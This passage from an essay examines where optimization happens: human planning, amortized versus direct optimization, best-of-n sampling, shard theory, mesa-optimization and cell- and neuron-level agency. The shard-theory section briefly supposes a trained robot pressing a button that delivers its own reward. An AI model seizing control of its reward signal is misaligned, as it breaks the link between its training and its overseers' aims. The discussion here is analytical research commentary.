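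Ngo questioned how much search good results require. A poet writing line by line may look only a few words ahead and consider a couple of possibilities, and still produce a highly optimized poem. He also pointed out that people's goals, styles of reasoning and conformity vary greatly between cultures, which is odd if a robust general search is at work in all people. If humans depart this far from Yudkowsky's picture, the first AI systems to surpass them might too. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one very abstract idea.

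Yudkowsky responded that humans are "broken things", and that such departures start to fade at the level of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann. One mathematician is weak evidence for a trend. Yudkowsky also said that people who fail to grasp an abstraction might feel that others trust it too much. That may be true, but someone with a bad abstraction could say the same about their critics. He admitted that he didn't know which exercises would teach the idea. Without them, an outsider can test little besides the rule-book argument and the calculations about subgoals.

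### Where the candidates come from

A planner can only choose among the candidates it considers, so proposing them may account for most of the optimization. Suppose that only one of 1,024 routes gets a traveller to the station in time, and that she thinks of four routes, including that one. If she picked one of the four at random, she would succeed one time in four instead of one time in 1,024. The process that produced the shortlist therefore contributed 8 bits of optimization, and it may have been habit, with no comparison of routes. Predicting and comparing the outcomes of the four routes adds the remaining 2 bits.

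Yudkowsky discussed a similar division of labour in mathematics. He thought that a theorem-proving machine might work with many shallow learned patterns, but would need something like the search in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, to provide direction. On this view, search is essential but does not supply most of the bits of optimization.

A better reply is that the shortlist may come from planning. The traveller may remember these four routes because she compared dozens when she moved to the city, and AlphaGo Zero trained the network that suggests its moves to imitate the results of its own search. Planning also helps when the suggestions are poor. If all four routes score badly, she can tell before she leaves home and keep looking, whereas if she acted out of habit she would set out without checking.

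These replies defend the planning view for unfamiliar situations. For a commuter on her two-hundredth trip, they mostly credit earlier planning. The objection seems right in her case, because the trip is too familiar for comparing options to add much.

### Habits learned from other people

People may also plan less than they appear to. The traveller might leave ten minutes to spare because her parents always did, and a teenager might apply to universities because everyone in the class is applying, without either of them imagining the hours or years ahead. Such behaviour would be hard to learn from rewards, because the reward comes long after the act, with many other acts in between. Imitation avoids this difficulty. On this account, cultural selection did much of the optimizing. If people copy those who do well, useful customs spread, and after many generations a person can seem to pursue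 a distant goal while following habits picked up from others.

The account fits Ngo's observation that people's goals and reasoning differ between cultures. Ngo had earlier asked Yudkowsky about people raised without any culture, who are bad at pursuing goals. Yudkowsky answered that such people lack conditions that their genes depend on, and so develop badly. This would explain why humans need culture, but not whether culture gives them habits or an ability to plan.

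The objection also confuses where a skill came from with what it does. Children learn long division from other people, and it still gives them the answer to a sum that nobody has done before. If a woman's grandmother taught her to list her options and imagine how each would turn out, she is still planning when she does so. A better test is whether people cope with problems for which no custom exists. The participants who planned journeys in a scanner were using a virtual subway network, so they can't have inherited customs for getting around it. But those journeys were short, as were the laboratory tasks used to measure how many steps ahead people look, so the objection remains serious for plans that span years.

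### A planner whose goals come from below

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives planning a large role in the brain but thinks its goals come from elsewhere. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world during life, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. Evolution fixed most of the steering subsystem's rules.

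The steering subsystem has to reward the right thoughts without understanding them. Byrnes's earlier essay *Inner alignment in the brain* uses the example of spiders. A simple visual system in the midbrain detects something black and scuttling, and triggers a flinch and a racing heart. The neocortex learns the much richer concept of a spider, but the neurons that represent it aren't in a predetermined place, so evolution couldn't wire an instinct directly to them.

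To solve this, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from whatever the learning subsystem is representing. After a few encounters with spiders, just thinking about one can trigger the prediction and the fear. One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. In terms of the traveller's six steps, the learning subsystem supplies the model and the candidates, but the scores ultimately depend on signals from older and lower structures.

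The strength and direction of optimization could then have different sources. If the traveller dreads the visit and wants to miss her train, the same model and the same search can make her late just as reliably. The number of bits of optimization may be the same even though her ranking of the outcomes is reversed. Soares similarly said in the 2021 debate that the theorems about coherent plans don't determine what the plans aim at.

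A defender of the planning view can accept all this, because the view is about what makes unlikely outcomes happen, and someone who wants to catch a train still has to find a route. But steering and planning aren't fully separate, because the steering signals also affect what the learner practises. They direct human infants toward faces and voices, and young squirrels toward acorns, so they help determine which problems the planner will later be good at.

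The evidence for Byrnes's account is suggestive. *Asterisk* cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had built many specific rules into those regions. Researchers have also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. But the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes has withdrawn parts of his earlier version, including a proposed rule for how the brain rewards the neocortex for anticipating a reaction. A direct test would change the steering signals and the planning machinery separately. If Byrnes is right, changing the signals should alter what an animal pursues while leaving its existing skills mostly intact, and damaging the planning machinery should make the animal worse at getting what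 it still wants.

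## The view that learning or evolution did the optimizing beforehand

According to Byrnes, evolution produced the rules that ultimately score a person's plans. Some researchers go further and argue that evolution and learning also produced most of the skill. In their view, a traveller who catches her train is mainly using solutions that natural selection and years of practice had already found. "Level" here means a timescale, either the slow outer loop of evolution and learning or the moment of action.

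### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, borrowed a pair of terms from Bayesian statistics for this contrast. A direct optimizer works out its answer when the case arises:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y} L(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the present case, $y$ is a possible answer, and the loss $L$ is higher for worse answers. "Arg min" means the $y$ with the lowest loss. The traveller looks for this $y$ when she compares three routes, with the chance of missing her train as the loss.

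An amortized optimizer learns from cases that already have solutions:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(y_i, f_\phi(x_i)\right)$$

The dataset holds $N$ cases $x_i$ with their solutions $y_i$. The function $f_\phi$ is usually a neural network with adjustable weights $\phi$, and $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the stored solution. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average error. When a new case $x$ arrives, the system only has to compute $f_{\hat{\phi}}(x)$. (Millidge's own formulas use the notation of Bayesian inference. These follow a simpler version that a reader proposed in the comments.)

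The first formula minimizes how bad the answer to the current case is. The second minimizes the distance from past answers, so a system trained on bad solutions gives bad answers quickly.

To amortize work is to spread it over many uses. A chess program that searches builds a new tree of possible moves for each move it makes. A network takes a great deal of computation to train, but afterwards it needs only one pass to choose each move. However, Millidge points out that a network that learns from examples has to see millions of games, while a searching program can play well with only the rules of chess and enough computing power.

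In unfamiliar cases, such as the closure of the traveller's subway line, direct optimization does better if its model and loss are right for the new problem, while an amortized system depends on how well its function generalizes. But direct optimization has trouble when there are many possible actions, when chance matters a lot, or when important facts are hidden. Millidge adds in the comments that small errors in a model grow quickly over a long plan, so practical controllers replan at every step.

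Millidge also writes that with unlimited computing power, direct optimization would find the best answer, while amortized optimization would only model its dataset as well as possible. A reader objected that anyone with unlimited computing power would use it to generate more data. This seems right, and it means an amortized system's limit depends on whatever process supplies its solved cases.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

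In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question (for example, 16), a second program scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is a simple form of direct optimization, because the system generates and compares candidates for each new question.

Selection makes high-scoring answers more likely than they were in the original model. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer that selection might return, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and then average over the answers it returns. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

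$$D_{\text{KL}} \leq \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. A nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so the shift is at most 2.65 bits.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, can give a value that is far too high. If a model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time, the best of 16 is almost always the good one. This only doubles the good answer's probability, so the divergence is about 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with long pieces of text.

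Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than 60 times as much computation but raises the bound only from 1.84 to 5.9 nats. The best of 16 answers still outscores a new answer from the original model up to 16 times out of 17, because if all 17 scores differ, each answer is equally likely to be the best.

Yudkowsky's measure gives a different number because it is based on how high an answer ranks, not how far the probabilities have moved. If no two answers tie, the best of 16 random answers scores about 4.9 bits on average, compared with 1.4 for a single one.

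A developer can do this selection in advance by collecting 10,000 questions, keeping the best of 16 answers to each, and training the model to give those answers directly. Meta used best-of-n answers in this way to train its Llama 2 models. Generating the dataset takes 160,000 answers. After that, each new question takes one answer instead of 16, which saves 15. Not counting the computation used for training, the savings make up for generating the dataset after about 10,700 new questions.

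If the training worked perfectly, the new model would give every answer with the same probability as best-of-16 selection, so no one could tell from the answers alone which system had written them. Both would differ from the original model by the same amount, up to 1.84 nats. Best-of-16 would do the selecting after each question, while the new model would rely on selection done during training.

The two systems could behave differently on questions unlike the 10,000 in the dataset. Selection would still compare 16 new answers, while the trained model would rely on what it had learned from other questions. But the scoring program is usually a trained network too, and it may misjudge unfamiliar answers. Taking more samples then makes it more likely that one gets a high score by mistake. So even this simple search depends on amortized optimization for both its candidates and its scores.

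### Learning to fit the world without a theory of it

The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) apply a similar idea to the brain in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit", adjusting huge numbers of connections until their responses fit the world. This is a kind of amortized optimization, because the fitting happens before a particular case arises. They compare it to evolution, which produced eyes and wings without any theory of optics or flight.

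For their demonstration, they trained a network with about 180,000 adjustable weights on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. Within that range, the network predicted new points as well as the equation for the curve did. Outside it, the predictions were useless, because the network had not learned the rule behind the curve.

Hasson and colleagues then changed the task so that the curve followed the sine function only between −5 and 5 and varied arbitrarily outside that range. They trained the network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, and it predicted new points well across the whole range, which the sine equation could not have done. They conclude that a system with enough varied examples doesn't need the rule, because most new cases fall between old ones.

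The examples must also have some structure for the network to learn. Hasson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a network memorized randomly assigned labels for a set of images but failed on new images. When trained on the same images with correct labels, the same network could label new ones. A trained network's skill therefore comes partly from structure in the world and from the people who labelled the data.

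The account is plausible for perception. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) reports simulations suggesting that a system could learn to see by direct fit, using how one view of an object changes into the next. The simulations are stronger evidence that this method could work than that chicks use it.

Planning is harder for this view to explain because it helps most in unusual situations. A defender could say that today's subway closure is similar to last month's, so it falls between past cases. This may be true, but it makes the account hard to test unless someone specifies in advance which cases count as similar. Hasson and colleagues also granted that the networks of their time fell short on some high-level cognitive tasks.

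### Agents that repeat what was rewarded

Shard theory applies the same view to motivation. AI safety researchers developed it to explain how training gives an agent its values. In this theory, rewards leave an agent with many separate drives and habits, called shards, which become active in situations like those that formed them. According to Millidge, the theory mainly describes amortized agents, which repeat and generalize behaviour that earned rewards in the past rather than pursuing reward itself.

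Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that shows why this is plausible. A network learning to play the video game Pong repeatedly decides whether to move its paddle up or down. It plays 100 games of about 200 decisions each and wins 12. Training then makes all 2,400 decisions from the winning games a little more likely and all 17,600 from the losing games a little less likely. This discourages many good decisions that were made in lost games, but over thousands of games such errors average out and the network improves. The score changes the network's weights during training, but the network doesn't need to represent the score to play.

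Suppose a robot gets a reward for each cup it puts in a dishwasher, and after training someone leaves the button that delivers rewards within its reach. A direct optimizer whose objective was reward would press the button if it knew what the button did. Shard theory predicts that the robot will probably keep loading cups, because no reward ever strengthened button-pressing. If the robot had pressed the button by accident during training, it might well have learned to keep pressing it.

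The theory's central claim is about what a trained agent pursues and doesn't specify how much the agent plans. The robot could compare several paths around a table on its way to the dishwasher without considering reward.

Some agents are also hard to classify. In Q-learning, an agent learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Millidge calls this amortized because the estimates come from training. But the agent scores several actions before choosing one, so it performs a small search, although it doesn't simulate each action's outcome.

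### Why outer loops can afford to optimize everything

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, took the view further in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (2023). The essay distinguishes partial optimization, which a system applies to particular tasks such as choosing a chess move or planning a trip, from total optimization, in which everything a system does serves the same fixed goals. DragonGod argues that total optimization in the real world takes too much computation for an intelligent system to do as it acts, but that outer loops such as evolution and training can do it.

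DragonGod gives three reasons for this view. Outer loops have far more computing power, since evolution can use a whole population over many generations. They also have more time, while a robot may have to act within a fraction of a second. And their problem is simpler because they can use what actually happened instead of predicting it. If people pursued reproductive success directly, a child would have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect the number of children she would later have. Instead, she avoids stubbing her toe because it hurts, since evolution has already linked injury to pain.

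The argument is convincing about stubbed toes and most of what people do from minute to minute. But evolution is "total" only in the sense that selection can act on any trait, since any trait can affect reproduction. It is still limited to the variants that happen to exist.

A commenter questioned whether evolution does enough selecting to account for most of the optimization. If half of all children die before they can reproduce, their deaths provide at most 1 bit of selection per generation. Choosing one sperm out of 100 million would add about 26.5 bits if the best one always won, but it surely doesn't. The commenter put the total at a generous 75 bits per generation and estimated that a programmer who writes 1,000 lines of code in a day produces about a thousand times that many bits. Another commenter thought the true figure for evolution was probably 1 to 5 bits per generation.

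But this second commenter also argued that evolution selects on a much better criterion, because it tests whole organisms in a complex world. A day of programming can't include 75 bits of selection for brain designs that produce intelligence, since nobody could evaluate the designs that fast. The reply is good because bits measured against different rankings aren't comparable. Even at one bit per generation, evolution could accumulate a million bits over a million generations, although harmful mutations would undo some of that. And the programmer's thousand lines draw on years of learning, so not all the optimization in them happened that day.

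DragonGod described the essay as thinking out loud and conceded that its claim is less true of humans, who now live in surroundings very different from those they evolved in. Cultural selection, which is also an outer loop, may have done some of the optimizing since then. But the concession still weakens the claim for humans, who plan more than any other species.

### A slow loop that corrects a fast one

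Gwern argues that many systems need both timescales because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A business whose only feedback was whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of information about billions of decisions, so finding out which ones were mistakes would take a great many businesses and failures. Companies therefore use faster measures, such as daily users, and adjust to them every week. These measures can mislead, since a company can gain users while losing money on each of them, but bankruptcy eventually removes the companies that get this badly wrong.

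DeepMind built the same arrangement into a system that learned to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Each of 30 agents did most of its learning during matches, from points for events such as capturing a flag. Points arrive often, so an agent can learn a lot from one match, but an agent that collects points may still coordinate badly and lose. A slower process therefore compared the agents by who won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. It also adjusted how much each event was worth to an agent, which kept the points tied to winning.

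The outer loop in this arrangement can be essential even if it contributes few bits, because it keeps the faster process optimizing for the right criterion. It also has to act often enough to have an effect. Gwern notes that companies don't improve steadily as species do, because a successful company can't make accurate copies of itself. Bankruptcy may remove the worst companies without producing ever better ones.

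### When training produces a planner

Millidge expected advanced AI to combine direct and amortized optimization, as people do, so a trained system could still do some optimizing of its own. But he thought the networks of 2022 were unlikely to contain powerful direct optimizers. Many process their input in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, with no loops and no way to branch as a tree search does.

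Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer needs, and that networks without loops can compute a very wide range of things. For example, one layer of a network could estimate the traveller's chances with the bus, the subway and walking at the same time, and the following layers could pick the highest. The network would then have compared the predicted results of three actions in a single pass. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps ahead such a network can look, and its width limits how many options it can consider, but neither limit rules out planning.

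Language models also have a kind of loop, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. A model can write down a plan, find a fault in it, and try another. Millidge described step-by-step reasoning in text as a very basic form of direct optimization. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which makes the limits of a single pass less important.

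Another reader objected to the claim that amortized systems "just" model a distribution, arguing that almost anything fits that description. For example, a network that predicts the moves of a search-based chess program models a distribution of moves, but it might do so by remembering similar positions or by running its own search. The description specifies which outputs follow which inputs, but not how the network produces them.

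Intelligent behaviour is not reliable evidence of planning. One reader argued that language models must contain something close to search, since they imitate people who pursue goals. Another replied that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour. Gwern's essay describes a network in a maze where the reward switches between the left and right arms from time to time. The ideal solution would consider every possible sequence of future observations, but a trained network may simply count its recent failures and change sides after a certain number. That network adapts to the switches and would look intelligent to an observer, but it doesn't plan. Finding out whether a network plans requires evidence from inside it, and researchers have found signs of planning in some networks.

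There is also a reason to expect training to produce planners. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019) offers a toy model in which an outer loop has a fixed amount of optimization power, $P$, to divide. It can spend an amount $x$ on building a system that optimizes for itself, and the rest on preparing answers to $N$ kinds of situation. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P-x}{N} + f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the optimization that the trained system does when it acts. The prepared part has to be shared among all $N$ kinds of situation, but the system can apply all of $f(x)$ to whichever one it meets.

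Suppose $P$ is 1,000, and building a planner uses 600 of it and adds 20 in every situation. With 10 kinds of situation, prepared answers alone give 1,000/10 = 100 for each kind, while the planner and the remaining preparation give 400/10 + 20 = 60. With 100 kinds, prepared answers alone give 10 for each kind, while the planner and the remaining preparation give 4 + 20 = 24. In this example, building the planner is better when there are more than 30 kinds of situation.

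The model assumes that preparing for one situation doesn't help with any other. Trained networks do generalize, so the real threshold could be much higher. Yudkowsky's argument against rule books has the same weakness. Still, the model explains how evolution, which does no planning, could favour brains that plan.

Learning and planning can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose training makes a single answer from a model as good as the best of 16 from the original. Picking the best of 16 answers from the trained model then gives a result as good as the best of 256 from the original, with training and selection each contributing a factor of 16. AlphaZero repeats a similar cycle many times, as its network learns from its searches and then guides better ones.

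In other cases the contributions of learning and planning overlap. Suppose the traveller always arrives on time when she compares routes. She would arrive on time only once in 1,024 trips if she had learned nothing, or if she kept what she has learned but picked a route at random. Learning then makes a difference of 10 bits, and so does planning. The combined difference is also 10 bits, not 20, because her planning is one of the things she learned.

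## The view that every level optimizes

Planning and learning can both be necessary for the same success, and the last of the four views extends this to every part of a system. Its supporters think that cells, tissues, brain areas and whole animals all optimize, each by its own criterion. "Level" here means a rank in a control hierarchy, but the ranks are nested, since cells make up tissues and tissues make up a body, so it is easy to count the same work twice. If a wound closes because skin cells divide and move, "the tissue healed itself" may just be a coarser description of what the cells did. The view adds something to an account of the cells when the tissue and its cells have different targets, so that an experimenter could change one target without changing the other.

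### Cells and tissues with targets of their own

The biologist Michael Levin applies the view to the body. In *Darwin's agential materials* (2023), he argues that cells are not passive building material, because they descend from single-celled organisms that could already respond to their surroundings in many ways. He thinks cells, tissues and organs all keep some of this ability to solve problems.

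His favourite examples are about growth. A salamander that loses a limb regrows it and stops when the limb is complete. If experimenters scramble a tadpole's face, its organs move along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog's face. No brain plans these changes, but they are optimization in Flint's sense because many starting points lead to the same small set of outcomes.

Planarian flatworms provide better evidence that the target is separate from the machinery that reaches it. A piece of a planarian normally regrows into a worm with one head. Researchers altered the electrical signals between cells, without changing any genes, and produced a line of worms that permanently has two heads. The cells can still regenerate a body, but they build a different one. A sceptic could answer that a light switch also stays where someone leaves it, so a lasting change isn't always a change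 of goal.

In Scientific American's *New Clues about the Origins of Biological Intelligence*, Rafael Yuste and Levin explain how a higher level might use lower ones without directing every detail. Each group of cells has a few trigger points that can activate the whole group, much as a Hopfield network can recover a complete pattern from part of one. In one experiment on mice, activating as few as two neurons could set off a visual perception and the associated behaviour. In other work, a simple electrical pattern led cells to build an eye on a tadpole's gut. The pattern determined that an eye would form, and the cells handled the details of building it.

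### A neuron that controls its own inputs

The neuroscientist Dmitri Chklovskii and his colleagues make a similar claim about single neurons in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (Moore, Genkin and colleagues, 2024). In the standard model, which dates from the 1940s, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Chklovskii's team instead proposes that a neuron is a feedback controller whose firing pushes its own future inputs toward a preferred state. The proposal applies especially to neurons beyond the early stages of sensing.

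Such a neuron senses only the signals that reach its synapses, the junctions where other neurons connect to it. It controls only its own firing. But its signals affect other neurons, and some of these connect back to it. Longer loops run through the muscles, the outside world and the senses. Everything on these loops is the neuron's environment. In the simplest version of the theory, one number $x$ describes the state of that environment, and it changes as follows:

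$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$$

Here $u$ is the neuron's output, $a$ determines how the state changes by itself, and $b$ is the strength of the output's effect. The target is $x = 0$.

Let $a$ be 1.5 and $b$ be 0.5. Without control, a state of 2 grows to 3 and then to 4.5. If the neuron instead multiplies the state of 2 by −3 and outputs −6, the next state is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0. (A negative output can stand for firing less than usual.) The best multiplier is −a/b. A synapse multiplies the signal passing through it, so a synapse of the right strength can provide this control by itself.

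However, the neuron has no information about $a$ or $b$. Control engineers usually estimate such numbers first and then calculate the best response, which is probably too much computation for one cell. Moore and colleagues use a newer method that calculates a response directly from past experience. Suppose the neuron has been in a state of 1 twice. The first time, its output was 1 and the next state was 2. The second time, its output was −1 and the next state was 1. Doubling the second record and subtracting the first gives a state of 1, an output of −3 and a next state of 0. Because the environment is linear, any such combination of real events is also a possible event, so −3 is the right response to a state of 1.

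A neuron wouldn't need to store these records because, according to Moore and colleagues, it could set the strength of the synapse from running totals alone of how its inputs and outputs vary together. In the previous view's terms, this is amortized optimization, but the learning happens inside a single cell and continues while the cell is in use.

The theory offers an explanation for why a synapse gets weaker when an input arrives just after the neuron fires. When an input arrives just before, the synapse gets stronger, which makes sense if the input helped cause the firing. The weakening is more puzzling, because a late input can't have affected the firing. But if the neuron is a controller, the late input carries information about the effect of its firing.

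On this view, random variation in a neuron's output also helps it learn. If the output were always −3 times the state, every record would be a multiple of every other, and the neuron could learn nothing new from them. Moore and colleagues simulated a controller whose environment changed partway through. Without noise, the controller failed to adapt, and a small jolt drove the state far from zero. With a little noise in its output, it found the new best response and recovered quickly.

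Moore and colleagues call each of these explanations circumstantial but think that together they strongly support the theory. Chklovskii was more cautious in a later interview with Paul Middlebrooks (*Dmitri Chklovskii outlines how single neurons may act as their own optimal feedback controllers*, 2025), where he called the idea a hypothesis that no decisive experiment has confirmed. He also said he hadn't expected it to explain the synapse result, which counts in its favour. Still, the theory mainly explains facts that were already known, and some of those facts have other explanations.

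Two gaps matter more for the claim about levels. First, Chklovskii doesn't know where a neuron's target comes from. The target must include stability, since a loop that amplifies its own signals will run out of control, but a neuron that only had to keep things stable could stay silent. Second, the 2024 model covers one neuron and treats all the others as its environment, so it doesn't show that many such controllers would together produce anything useful. Chklovskii believes synapses, brain areas and whole brains can be controllers too. He compares the brain to a market economy, in which people pursue their own objectives and the right rules make the result good for everyone.

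### Units that each follow their own reward

Researchers in machine learning had been looking for such rules since the 1980s. In *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, Barto and Anderson (1985) noted that a network of neuron-like units can be built to carry out any function, but that it is hard to find a procedure for the network to learn one. Barto's answer was to make the units self-interested. Each unit varies its actions at random and becomes more likely to repeat an action that is followed by a reward. It needs no information about how the rest of the network works.

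Suppose two units both get a reward of 1 whenever exactly one of them fires. At first each fires half the time, so firing and staying silent are equally rewarding. Then, by chance, unit 2 begins to fire 60% of the time. Unit 1's average reward is now 0.4 when it fires and 0.6 when it doesn't, so it learns to fire less. This makes firing more rewarding for unit 2. Eventually one unit always fires and the other never does, so they have divided the work even though neither unit's learning rule refers to the other.

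The same learning rule can also leave the units stuck with a lower reward than they could get. Suppose the reward is 2 if both units fire, 1 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. If each fires only one time in ten, the average reward is 0.2 for firing and 0.9 for staying silent. Both learn to stay silent and end up with half the reward they could have had, because neither can increase it by changing its behavior alone.

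A shared reward also gives little information about any one unit in a large network. In a network of 100 units, for example, each unit might choose between two actions at random, with a shared score that goes up by one point for every correct choice. A unit's own choice changes the score by 1, while the other 99 choices typically make it vary by about 5. The unit needs roughly 400 trials before the difference in average score between its two actions is twice the standard error, compared with 16 trials in a network of five units.

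Ott (2020), in *Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested networks of self-interested units on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the units received only the reward for balancing, single-layer networks took 7,691 attempts on average to reach the required score. Networks with two or five layers, run ten times each, never reached it within the limit of 20,000 attempts.

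Ott then added rewards that depended on what happened near each unit. These rewarded a unit for firing, for helping to keep the right share of its layer active, and for firing just before the units it connected to, and penalized it for being always active or always silent. With both these and the balancing reward, the networks with one, two and five layers took 1,480, 1,910 and 4,824 attempts, respectively.

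The result suggests that local rewards can make up for an uninformative shared one, but it is preliminary and comes from one easy task. Extra layers slowed learning even with the added rewards. Each "neuron" was itself a neural network, which makes it much more capable than Barto's simple units. Ott also chose the local rewards by hand, although he criticizes AI researchers for relying on handcrafted solutions. The person who sets the rewards does some of the optimizing, as does an engineer who picks the weights of a Hopfield network.

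### When cells can fix what genes get wrong

In living things, evolution would have to do that work. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* (Shreesha and Levin, 2023) simulates what happens to evolution when cells can solve problems for themselves. Each embryo is a row of cells, and a gene gives each cell a number. An embryo is fitter the closer its numbers are to ascending order.

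In "hardwired" embryos, the genes fixed the order of the cells for life. In "competent" embryos, neighbouring cells in the wrong order could swap places before selection, up to a maximum number of swaps that Shreesha and Levin call the competency level. For example, an embryo with the genes 3, 1, 2 has only one of its three pairs of numbers in the right order. One swap gives 1, 3, 2, with two pairs right, and a second gives 1, 2, 3. Selection acts on the improved order, but the offspring inherit 3, 1, 2.

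Most populations had 100 embryos. In each generation, the fittest 10% survived and exchanged parts of their genes to produce a new population, in which each embryo had a 60% chance of a mutation. Hardwired populations took well over 200 generations to reach a perfect order. Populations whose embryos could make 400 swaps took fewer than six. But the competent populations' genes improved for only a few generations before levelling off, because selection can't favour better genes when the cells' swaps fully make up for worse ones.

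Competent embryos also tended to take over mixed populations. When they started as 30% of the population, 10 swaps were enough for them to dominate. At 10%, they needed 75. At 2.5%, even 95 swaps only brought them level with the hardwired embryos.

In another experiment, a gene set the competency level, so the level could evolve. It started between 1 and 15 and settled at about 470. Within about 20 generations, the quality of an embryo's genes no longer correlated with its fitness as an adult. Shreesha and Levin calculate that 364 swaps would by then have been enough to put the cells in order. A random row of 50 cells needs about 612, because half of its 1,225 pairs start out in the wrong order and each swap corrects exactly one. So the inherited order saved about two-fifths of the swaps, and the cells made the rest. The hundred or so swaps beyond 364 made no difference to fitness, so nothing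 selected for them and the number could drift.

The result depends on competency not reducing fitness. When Shreesha and Levin subtracted a small amount of fitness for each unit of competency, the embryos still reached a perfect order in under 20 generations. But over 3,000 generations, selection kept improving their genes and reduced their competency, so the order came to depend on the genes rather than on the cells' behaviour. Nobody knows how much such abilities burden a real cell, so we can't tell from the simulation which of these outcomes to expect in nature.

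Levin thinks it may still explain planarians, which have very disorderly genomes and very reliable bodies. That is a reasonable guess, but the simulation leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Every swap a cell makes also improves the order of the whole row, so a cell's target can never conflict with the embryo's. The programmers gave the cells this rule, and evolution only had to set how often they used it. Levin would reply that real cells also inherit abilities from their single-celled ancestors. But evolution had to produce those abilities too, so this only means that it did part of the work earlier.

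Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, argues more generally that a system adapts better when it delegates adapting to its lower levels. A traveller whose legs adjust to ice can keep to her route, but if her legs were rigid she would have to plan every step. Shreesha and Levin's competent embryos support Bennett's argument as long as delegation carries little penalty. Their experiment that penalized delegation shows that it can also be temporary, with a system giving it up once it has found a fixed solution.

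### Theories of agents made of agents

If every level optimizes, the same theory might describe all of them. Richard Ngo has been looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency that would apply equally to a part of a mind, a person, a company and a country. He thinks the usual theory, in which an agent maximizes expected utility, fails when agents combine.

His example is two people, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. Suppose that they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities. With ten slices and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, if Alice gets $s$ slices, the average is

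$$0.6s + 0.4(10 - s) = 4 + 0.2s$$

This weighted average is highest when Alice gets all ten slices. If the weights are equal, the average is 5 however they divide the cake, so the merged agent doesn't care who gets it. No choice of weights makes it prefer five slices each. Ngo concludes that a group of agents is better described as following a procedure that each member benefits from following honestly, such as letting one person cut and the other choose. He suggests that a mind might combine its parts' predictions through something like a betting market, choose actions by auction, and settle its values by vote.

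The example is a good argument against modelling every group as a single maximizer, but it has little bearing on cells. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo assumes that an agent's parts understand their situation well enough to bargain over it. He grants that this is plausible for something like a whole worldview within a mind, but less so for lower-level parts.

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, also wants a theory with the same kind of object at every level, and he says a good mathematical version doesn't exist yet. In the meantime he uses a test from Dennett. A group counts as an agent if treating it as one, with beliefs and goals, helps predict what it will do. A company usually passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't, because its behavior is easier to predict from the individual shoppers.

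A reader of Kulveit's essay proposed a small model in which agency at one level doesn't carry over to the next. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss, each may have a good reason, since a player who expects the other to exploit any predictable choice does best by being unpredictable. But no goal for the pair makes two tosses better than every other choice, because an average of several results can't beat the best of them. The pair then has no goal, even though each player does. If both players choose heads outright, we can ascribe a goal to the pair as well. So even if every neuron is an agent, showing that a brain area is one takes a separate argument.

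### Do neurons aim at anything?

Dennett once recommended thinking of neurons as tiny agents and asking what they get out of their work. He suggested that they take on new work because neurons without any stop receiving chemicals they need and eventually die. When a researcher stitched two of a monkey's fingers together, the brain areas that represented those fingers shrank, which freed space for other uses. The areas soon grew back after the stitches came out. People who wear a blindfold for eight weeks begin to use their visual cortex to read Braille.

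Critics answered that neurons don't aim at anything, and that their behavior looks more like load balancing. Programmers use a data structure called a red-black tree, which evens out its branches whenever one gets too long. Each step only fixes a violation of a local rule that doesn't refer to branch length, though the process seems purposeful from outside. Dennett's defenders pointed to bacteria, which are much simpler than neurons and eat the better of two nutrients first. This makes it plausible that a cell could have a goal, but rebalancing is poor evidence of one, as the red-black tree shows.

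Some people also argued that because many neurons die early in life, the survivors might be those that are good at staying alive. This would require strong selection among neurons, but a single lifetime probably has too little selection to build a complicated strategy.

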